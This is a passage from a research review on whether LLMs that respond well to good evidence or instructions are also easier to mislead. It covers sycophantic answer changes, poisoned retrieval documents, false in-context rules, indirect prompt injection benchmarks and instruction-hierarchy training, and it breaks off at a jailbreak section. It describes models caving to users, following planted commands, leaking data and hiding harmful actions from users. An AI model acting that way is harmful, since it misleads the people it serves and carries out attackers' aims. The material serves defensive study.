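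In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models and replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, a comparison that Lee lacked. In one task, six of the models had to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether one of them ended above a certain number.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern as Lee's Qwen models, but more strongly. Objections prompted it to check its work. It visibly redid the calculation in 15% of its replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations ended with the right answer. After a mild challenge, it abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones.

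Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Both models come from the same company and changed their answers often, but Haiku mostly caved while the other mostly corrected its mistakes. Sinha (2026) similarly concluded from seven assistants in *SycoBench-600* that being willing to change answers doesn't by itself make a model selective about when to change them.

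Written reasoning can also make a model more likely to keep a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full calculation that contained a planted error. When the user challenged the result without proposing an alternative, the model kept it more often than when the same wrong result appeared without the calculation. It still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% of replies to one such challenge and 38% of replies to another, and it abandoned a sound calculation in only 6% and 4%, respectively.

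The kind of challenge matters as much as the size of the model. On moral questions, the models that moved most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that moved most when a user merely disputed the answer (rank correlation −0.01). Lee's challenge only disputes the answer, while Ma's proposes a wrong alternative, so a defence against one may do little against the other. In *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right, and rebuttals with citations produced the most from right to wrong.

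Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, challenged 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters by telling them that several other models unanimously disagreed and naming a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, more accurate models kept more of their right answers (r = 0.67) but accepted fewer corrections (r = −0.42). This supports the hypothesis in a larger and more varied sample than Ma's. Part of the pattern may arise because the questions that stronger models get wrong tend to be harder.

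Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, all of which required an immediate answer. Every prompt that significantly improved resistance also significantly reduced the acceptance of corrections. The strongest published prompt, Reflection, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. To avoid this, they wrote another prompt telling the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it also increased resistance while reducing the acceptance of corrections.

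Letting the models reason first was the only method that improved both behaviours. In the MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer, the share of right answers they kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6 points. This supports Lee's result, in larger models and with a different kind of pressure. But on very hard science questions and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, reasoning improved one behaviour but worsened the other. The models couldn't reliably check those answers themselves, so any improvement in judgment would have to come from evidence in the prompt.

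## Do models that use good evidence well also absorb bad evidence?

Many AI assistants get evidence through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data. But the search ranks documents by relevance, so a false page on the right subject can reach the prompt as easily as a true one.

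A knowledge conflict arises when pieces of information available to a model contradict each other. A survey cited by *MillStone* (2025) lists three kinds: a document can contradict what the model learned in training, two documents can contradict each other, or the model can have learned contradictory things. The first kind bears most directly on gain and loss, because a model that follows documents over what it learned in training will correct a wrong answer when the document is right but also abandon a right answer when the document is wrong.

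### One good document or one bad one

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, came close to running the three-prompt test. They asked six models 27 questions about medical treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each model answered with no document, then with a single web page that human assessors had judged either correct and credible or harmful. Amirshahi and colleagues report only accuracy, so the gains and losses below are new calculations from their results for neutrally worded questions.

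| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 9.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 17.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 12.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 27.0 | 34.4 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 29.8 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 29.6 | 29.3 |

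The models that gained most from good evidence lost least to bad evidence, with a correlation of −0.95 between gain and loss. But this is mostly an effect of the starting scores, which range from 63% to 89%. With a document, all six models ended up close together, so those that started high had little to gain and a lot to lose. Measured in log-odds, the correlation is only −0.42, which could easily be chance with six models. The starting scores are also imprecise, because each of the 27 questions is worth 3.7 points.

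A second set of 22 questions, about COVID-19, allows a fairer comparison because four of the models had the same starting score, 86.3%. GPT-4.1 gained 9.0 points with good evidence and lost 16.0 with bad evidence, while GPT-5 gained 8.5 and lost 6.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 6.5 and lost 20.1, and the DeepSeek model gained 6.5 and lost 24.3. Contrary to the hypothesis, the two models that gained slightly more also lost less, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

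The topic and the document mattered more than the choice of model. Amirshahi and colleagues also used pages that an AI had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. With one of these, every model scored below 5% on the general questions, but between 14.5% and 31.1% on those about COVID-19. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained models more heavily to resist misinformation about the pandemic.

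### Are the same models misled by every tool?

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that could call a web search, a second model that summarised documents, or a program that did arithmetic. The researchers replaced the correct information in each tool's output with a plausible error. The models passed on the error in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with summaries and 35.5% with arithmetic. Even on questions that the models could answer correctly without a tool, corrupted search results led them to the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. That rate was 33% to 40% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of questions.

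Correlations calculated from their table show that how often a model accepts errors from one tool only partly predicts how often it accepts them from another. Models that accepted more corrupted search results also tended to accept more corrupted arithmetic (r = 0.64), but accepting false summaries had almost no correlation with either (r = 0.16 and −0.11, respectively). Muse Glimmer passed on 68% of the errors from web search but only 5% of those in arithmetic. A single overall score would hide these differences, as it would with the twins' sensitivity to parents and peers.

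### Learning a false rule from examples

A prompt can also mislead through worked examples, which matters for the hypothesis because learning from examples in the prompt is one of the main benefits of responsiveness. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 700 false theories in seven subjects, with five versions of each. In one test case, a user claims that the force on a moving object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken, and gives three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. The correct force depends on the change in speed, so it is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

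The main score, the Reality Rate, is

right answers / (right answers + answers that follow the false rule)

and leaves out all other answers. Li and colleagues first compared Qwen3 base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Between the versions with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the score on ICLEval, a test of ordinary in-context learning, rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. The fall is small, and the 4- and 8-billion versions scored about the same as the smallest. A fair reading is that much better learning from good examples brought no better resistance to bad ones.

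Removing the examples raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.8 points, compared with 7.5 points for removing the user's statement of the theory.

Recent commercial and open models, except Gemini 3.5 Flash, did better than the base models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a Reality Rate of 55.1%, Kimi K3 44.8%, Qwen3.8-Max 42.4%, GLM-5.3 40.7%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 37.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. Some wrong answers may come from misreading the task, since a model could take three worked examples as a request to apply the user's theory, even though the question asks for the actual force.

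Li and colleagues then trained four base models in three ways. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks presented through examples. Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples. Their own method, Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), uses pairs of prompts that ask the same question. In one prompt the examples follow a rule that applies to the question, and in the other they follow a rule that the text describes as, for instance, private or not in use. Both prompts have the same right answer. Each cell shows the ICLEval score, then the Reality Rate.

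| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2%, 27.7% | 72.6%, 22.9% | 68.7%, 26.4% | 73.1%, 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7%, 27.5% | 75.9%, 24.3% | 74.9%, 9.8% | 76.0%, 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3%, 24.1% | 74.0%, 22.3% | 77.2%, 8.3% | 78.4%, 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3%, 20.5% | 68.0%, 4.3% | 64.7%, 20.3% | 69.3%, 43.3% |

In all eight cases, training with MetaICL or Symbol Tuning improved ordinary in-context learning and lowered the Reality Rate, though sometimes only slightly. This is some of the clearest within-model evidence for the hypothesis, because the same training made a model better at using good examples and easier to mislead with bad ones.

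J-ICL shows that the trade-off is avoidable. It produced the best in-context learning in all four models and raised the Reality Rate in three. The higher Reality Rate depended on the prompts with inapplicable rules. When Li and colleagues left them out, Qwen3-8B's Reality Rate fell to 17.3%, well below its level before training. This fits the earlier experiments on debates and reference notes, where training on both behaviours reduced the trade-off.

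J-ICL might only have taught the models to distrust words such as "private". To check, Li and colleagues described a rule as either private or official while stating that it applied to the question. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer under both descriptions in 97% of cases. J-ICL is only a partial fix, though, because all four models still followed the false rule more often than they gave the right answer.

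### Do larger models resist better?

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that larger models resist some kinds of misleading text better than smaller ones but are more affected by others. They put a short text before a question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong next word. With a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the effect fell from 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). With a random word, such as "Calculator", it rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models showed the same pattern.

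Their explanation is that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at rejecting text that conflicts with what they learned in training. That training can counteract a false statement about Germany, but not a meaningless word. This could also explain the Qwen3 results, since a false rule with three worked examples gives a model a strong pattern to copy.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models are more easily misled by false statements. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave models a false passage about questions they had answered correctly without help. The passage misled Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 64%, 71% and 85% of these questions, respectively. According to *MillStone*, the 2024 study that introduced the ConflictBank dataset also found larger models more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family. In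 the experiments by Yang and colleagues, however, larger models generally accepted fewer errors, though not with every tool.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. A larger model answers more questions correctly. These probably include more that it only just gets right, and a false passage can easily overturn those answers. So size alone doesn't reliably protect a model from false documents.

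### Telling a model to trust its documents

Developers often instruct a model to rely on the documents it receives, to stop it from inventing facts. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such instructions on 15 systems. They altered one statement in a document so that it supported a wrong answer, such as "Uncharted" instead of "Tomb Raider". A strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while a soft one let it override them with its own knowledge.

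On questions the systems had answered correctly without documents, the strict instruction raised the share of answers that followed the altered statement by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. On the trivia questions, it hardly changed average accuracy with unaltered documents.

A closer check of two models on 500 questions found that the strict instruction increased harmful changes by 14.0 and 9.7 points, but didn't measurably increase the share of wrong answers that accurate documents corrected. If the instruction had simply lowered the threshold for accepting documents, corrections should have increased too. However, the models may already have been accepting most documents on questions where they were unsure, which would leave little room for more corrections.

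The systems also differed under the soft instruction. These are averages for the trivia questions.

| Systems | Accuracy with unaltered documents | Misled by altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven leading models | 90.3% | 9.8% |
| Four small open models | 78.5% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents | 83.3% | 37.6% |

Developers had used reinforcement learning to train the search agents to find and use evidence. Compared with the small open models, the agents did better with good documents and worse with bad ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the leading models did best with both kinds of document. Zhou and colleagues warn that the groups differ in other ways besides training, so the comparison can't show that learning to search made the agents easier to mislead.

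An even stricter instruction can stop a model from using what it knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with an instruction to answer only from the documents supplied, and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The model declined to answer in all 147 runs when the passages were true but irrelevant. It had answered 83.7% correctly when it had no documents and was allowed to use its own knowledge. Accuracy fell to 77.6% with relevant, unaltered documents, because the search sometimes missed the passage the model needed.

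When Fasolino altered one, two or three passages, the model failed to answer 36%, 54% and 72% of the questions it had previously got right. In many of these cases it declined to answer instead of repeating the error, so these percentages overstate how often the altered passages misled it.

Asking a model to be cautious has its own drawback. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) gave three small models either good documents or a set in which one passage supported a wrong answer, and required them to answer or decline. The discrimination column is a new calculation using the signal-detection formulas, and it is rough because the misleading passages covered only some of the questions.

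| Instruction or check | Answered with good documents | Answered with a misleading document | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the documents | 91.7% | 58.2% | 1.2 |
| Decline if they are insufficient | 79.3% | 41.6% | 1.0 |
| Reason about this first | 78.5% | 37.8% | 1.1 |
| Decline if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 33.4% | 13.3% | 0.7 |
| Decline if a document conflicts with the model's memory | 54.7% | 14.0% | 1.2 |

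Each measure made the models less willing to answer from a misleading document, but none made them better at telling misleading documents from good ones. The instruction to decline worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing from the documents, but it failed with misleading documents because they appeared to contain the answer.

An instruction to verify worked better in Yang and colleagues' tool experiments. It reduced the share of errors that models passed on from each of the three tools, and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right. A model with tools can check a suspicious result by searching again or redoing the calculation.

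### Obeying a document or believing it

A model that repeats a false claim from a document may have been deceived or may only be following instructions. Wang and colleagues' results help distinguish these cases. Suppose a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One passage correctly gives the 2016 figure, and another falsely presents that figure as the 2015 wage. Both passages point to the same wrong answer, but only the second contains a false claim.

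Six open models first saw these passages with no instruction about how to use them. On questions they had answered correctly without help, the false passage led them to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time, and the true but inapplicable one did so 29.3% of the time. Obedience to an explicit instruction therefore can't explain these errors.

The researchers then told the models to answer only from applicable passages, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to decline if the passages were missing or in conflict. When the models saw only the false passage, following this instruction meant giving the wrong answer, which they did 69.4% of the time. A test that counted those answers as gullibility would penalise models for following instructions. *RAG-Stress* has the same problem in its strict condition, so its softer instruction gives a better estimate of how easily documents deceive a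 model.

When a model is given only the inapplicable passage, the instruction requires it to decline, so a wrong answer also violates the instruction. With the instruction, wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but right answers fell much further, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now declined 77.9% of the time. The instruction even lowered accuracy when the models were given only a correct passage, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

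Adding a correct passage, without the special instruction, was a better defence, cutting errors from the inapplicable passage to 0.9% and errors from the false one to 21.0%. The false passage misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct one and 3.9% when it came after it.

Models sometimes followed passages that they correctly judged inapplicable in a separate task. That task covered 200 of the questions, and the models judged 62.4% of the inapplicable passages correctly. On the questions where they judged correctly, they still followed the passage to the wrong answer 20.3% of the time, though they had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first.

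## Are better instruction-followers easier to hijack by prompt injection?

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants a command in a document, and the attack succeeds if the model carries out that command. A model that obeyed every instruction it read would obey the attacker's as well as the user's. By this reasoning, the better a model follows instructions, the easier it should be to hijack.

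*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argued, without testing it, that bigger models are more susceptible because they follow instructions better. But small models can be easy to hijack too. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted commands in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The agent, which ran on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, leaked sensitive data in about 89% of 480 runs.

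The argument leaves out that following instructions well includes ignoring instructions from sources with no authority to give them. Someone who asks for a summary of their inbox doesn't want the assistant to take orders from the emails. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes two ways a model can fail at this. It can treat untrusted text as an active instruction, or let that text override an instruction that should outrank it. Both are failures to follow the user's instructions properly.

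Ability still matters, because a model has to be able to do what the attacker wants:

hijack rate = share of planted commands the model accepts × share of accepted commands it can carry out

A weak model that accepts 80% of planted commands but can carry out only 30% of those has a hijack rate of 24%. A strong model that accepts only 25% but can carry out 96% of those has the same rate. If larger models are easier to hijack, it may be because they are better at carrying out commands, even if they are no more likely to accept planted ones.

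### Tests on small and older models

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, found the trade-off among four models that summarised product reviews. Three had no instruction tuning. The researchers trained them only to write summaries, hoping they would treat planted commands as more text to summarise. The fourth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already instruction-tuned. The attacks tried to make the models add a particular word or give the date.

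| Model | Summary quality (0 to 1) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% |

The correlation is almost exactly 1, but it depends heavily on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was the only instruction-tuned model of the four, so its 100% may reflect that training rather than its quality. The quality score is also biased in its favour, because it measures overlap with reference summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote. The other three models fall in the same order on both measures, but that would happen one time in six if the measures were unrelated.

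A larger test found that the bigger models in one family followed planted commands more often. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn documents into questions and answers for training other models. They inserted a short command into the middle of each passage. When the command conflicted with the requested task, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters followed it 26% of the time, the 4-billion version 74% and the 32-billion version 95%.

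Alimaskina and colleagues attribute the smallest model's resistance mainly to its inability to carry out the competing command. Another of their tests supports this explanation. The smallest Qwen3 complied 62% of the time when a command told it to replace its answer with a set phrase, but 96.5% of the time when it only had to put the phrase before its usual answer. It seems to have accepted most of the commands but failed to carry out the harder ones. Compliance also rose steeply with model size for only one of the five kinds of request, and it didn't rise steadily when the planted command demanded a particular data format.

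Older comparisons disagree. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that models that were larger or better at following instructions were not necessarily more robust. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (Ganiuly, 2025) found that GPT-4 resisted injection better than smaller open models and concluded that safety training mattered more than size, but it compared only a few models.

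*Raccoon* (2024) found evidence on both sides. It tested whether users could get models to reveal their hidden system prompts, and models that scored higher on a test of instruction-following revealed them more often. But when the researchers added an instruction to protect the prompt, the worst-case success rate of single attacks fell from about 99% to 3% for GPT-4 and from about 84% to 26% for GPT-3.5, while most other models improved much less. GPT-4's skill at following instructions may have made it vulnerable without the protective instruction, but it probably helped the model resist attacks once that instruction was added.

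### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models were acting as agents, so they could do things such as edit code, use a web page or manage email. Participants wrote the text that would appear in an email, file or page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

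Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was −0.31, which is far from significant (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the results are evidence against a strong trade-off but can't rule out a weak one. GPQA scores are also at best a rough guide to how well a model follows instructions, because they measure scientific knowledge and reasoning.

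Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

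The headline rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if it was also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the remaining checks in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

Participants could also choose which model to attack, although they didn't know the models' names, so some models may have faced more skilful attackers than others. To compare the models on the same attacks, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, now did better than Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). Against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, 16% succeeded.

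The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Resistance to injection therefore seems fairly general, at least for attacks of this kind, since models that withstand the hard attacks usually withstand the easy ones too.

### Doing the user's job and the attacker's

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well an agent serves its user and how often an attacker hijacks it. It tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs or organising files, with and without an attacker's command hidden in material the agent would read, such as files or program output. An AI judge decided whether the agent had followed the attacker and whether it had finished the user's task. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average.

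| Model | Attack success rate | User's job done, no attack | User's job done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did the user's tasks equally well when there was no attack, but attacks were more than three times as likely to succeed against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as against GPT-5.4. Llama 3.2 3B could do few of the tasks, but it followed attackers' instructions more often than GPT-5 did.

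A model's success rate when it is not under attack is a better measure of how well it follows a user's instructions than a science test, though it also depends on technical skill. Across the 18 models with figures for both, this rate has almost no correlation with attack success (r is about 0.07). Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most vulnerable model, r is −0.15. Neither correlation is close to statistically significant.

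Nguyen and colleagues calculated a different correlation, between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder general-knowledge test. It was −0.28, so models that knew more were hijacked slightly less, but this too is weak evidence. The calculation used only 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose very low rate of 3.2% came from a spending limit that cut its runs short. It left out GPT-5, a capable model that attackers often hijacked. Both choices probably made the correlation more negative, although leaving out the more robust GPT-5.4 had the opposite effect.

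Models that took more steps to do the jobs when nobody was attacking were also easier to hijack, and this correlation was stronger (r ≈ 0.50). But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs by the same model, the longer ones were no more likely to end in a hijack, so having more chances to read something harmful probably doesn't explain the correlation. Some other difference between the models, perhaps in how they were trained, may explain it. With about 15 models, it could also be chance.

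GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in opposite ways. GPT-5 often carried out a planted command alongside the user's job, as if it were a legitimate step in the work. It completed the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs and the attacker's in 26.3%. These add up to 120.6%, so it must have done both in at least 20.6% of the runs. In those runs, a user who checked only whether the job was finished would have noticed nothing wrong. Haiku 4.5 followed attackers much less often, but the share of users' jobs it finished fell by 22.4 percentage points under attack.

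Which model did better under attack depends on the measure. Attacks didn't make GPT-5 less likely to finish the user's job, while Haiku 4.5 rarely did the attacker's. Based on these figures, GPT-5 finished the user's job without following the attacker in somewhere between 68% and 74% of attacked runs, compared with between 44% and 53% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 did better by that measure, but one leaked password could harm a user far more than several unfinished jobs.

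Haiku 4.5's loss is also uncertain. When automatic tests rather than the AI judge checked the results, its success rate fell by only 9.2 points. The baseline without attacks comes from one run of each job, so each job changes the baseline success rate by 2.5 points. Open refusals explain almost none of the drop, because Haiku 4.5 refused in 0.1% of attacked runs.

The rankings may not carry over to the products people use. Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop was expected because an attack that works once doesn't always work again. However, the models most vulnerable in the original test were not always the most vulnerable in the commercial tools.

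### Telling a model to ignore planted commands

Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on five models, using jobs on which attacks had worked especially well. The most effective defence was an instruction to follow only the user's original request, with a reminder after every piece of text the model read. It cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 68.6 points, and its completion rate on users' jobs rose by 42.4 points. Attacks on Gemma 3 12B also succeeded less often, but its completion rate fell by 16.9 points.

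These results resemble those for GPT-4 in *Raccoon*. A model that readily follows planted commands may also readily follow an instruction to ignore them, so its hijack rate without that instruction can overstate how vulnerable it would be with it. But the most vulnerable model also had the most room to improve, and five models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Filtering out suspicious text can also work. Alimaskina and colleagues used simple keyword rules to remove sentences that looked like commands before the models read them. On average, the models followed planted commands 12.6% of the time, down from 87.7%, and the filter kept nearly all the clean text. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the rules could reword a command to get past them.

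### Ranking instructions by source

A more lasting approach is to train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024. Instructions from the company that provides the model come first, then those from the user, then any in content returned by a tool, such as a web page. OpenAI later added a level below the provider for developers who build applications on its models.

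Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Start with every possible reply and work down the levels. If B is the set of replies still allowed and C is the set that would satisfy the next level's instructions, then

new B = the replies in both B and C, if there are any; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose a developer requires answers in English, and a user asks for a summary of a web page. If the page contains an instruction to answer only in French, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the one on the page. But if the page contains an instruction to do something extra, such as emailing a copy of the summary to a stranger, a model could follow every instruction. Taken literally, the rule would allow the planted command unless a higher level had forbidden it. GPT-5 did something much like this in the *INFUSE* tests. So besides the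 ranking, a model has to learn that text from a tool is information and has no authority unless someone higher up has given it some.

By 2025, models still had trouble with such conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark from that year on which open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that a lower-ranking message could override a higher one by claiming expertise. Some researchers have tried to make the ranking harder to fake by marking every token with the level of its source, which is similar to the separate channel in conditional pretraining.

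Meta's SecAlign, also from 2025, trains a model to ignore commands in untrusted text. Nguyen and colleagues compared two SecAlign models with the Llama models they came from. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model was if anything slightly easier to hijack than the smaller one before the training, and slightly harder afterwards. The comparison didn't include the user's tasks, so it doesn't show whether the training made the models less useful.

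Guo and colleagues measured both. They trained GPT-5 mini on simple tasks in which a high-ranking message set a rule, such as keeping a number secret or using a certain format, and a lower-ranking one was designed to make the model break it. A second model wrote the attacks and kept revising them as GPT-5 mini improved. The tasks were easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually meant the model had followed the wrong instruction. A short program could check the result.

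| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the higher-ranking instruction (average of 16 tests) | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisted injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Score on GPQA Diamond | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
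| User preference score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training made the model much harder to hijack without affecting its scientific knowledge. Human attackers succeeded on fewer tasks even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task instead of 33. However, these were the kinds of task the model had trained on, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, was much smaller than on OpenAI's own test.

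The more robust model's ordinary chat answers were slightly less appealing. This trade-off would probably have been larger without training examples in which harmless requests looked forbidden and refusing them counted as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left those examples out, the model followed higher-ranking instructions slightly more often (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its compliance with harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. As with caving and correction, much of the trade-off came from training on only one side of the problem.

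A trade-off between robustness and capability may also return as a model gets safer. Adding defences to the original GPT-5 mini, such as repeating the higher-ranking instruction at the end of the prompt, made it more robust but slightly less capable. After the training, the same kinds of defence added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some reduced both.

### How robust are the newest models?

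By developers' own figures, resistance to prompt injection is improving rapidly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%, which cuts failures from about one in 27 to one in 480. When instructions of different rank conflicted, Astra made the right choice 99.99% of the time. OpenAI described Astra at its September release as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and it was also the company's hardest to hijack.

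The improvement also appears on an outside benchmark. The security firm Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks collected from such contests. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, an agent given a browsing task could reach only a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

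Persistent attackers remain a problem even when a single attempt rarely works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. The single-attempt rate is nine times the model's rate in the competition, but the competition counted every attempt, however weak, and usually required concealment as well.

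If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure is only 63%, which suggests that Opus 4.5 resisted attacks almost completely in some situations and was much easier to hijack in others.

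## Are more responsive models easier to jailbreak?

A model can resist a planted command by checking where it came from. This defence fails against a jailbreak because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model would normally follow. Checking the facts doesn't help much either, since a request for help with a weapon may contain no false claim. The model has to judge the request itself and sometimes refuse the user.

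Loss has a slightly different meaning here because a jailbroken model may do the forbidden task very well. It is the increase in how often the model complies with harmful requests, compared with when they are worded plainly. The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Learning from harmful examples

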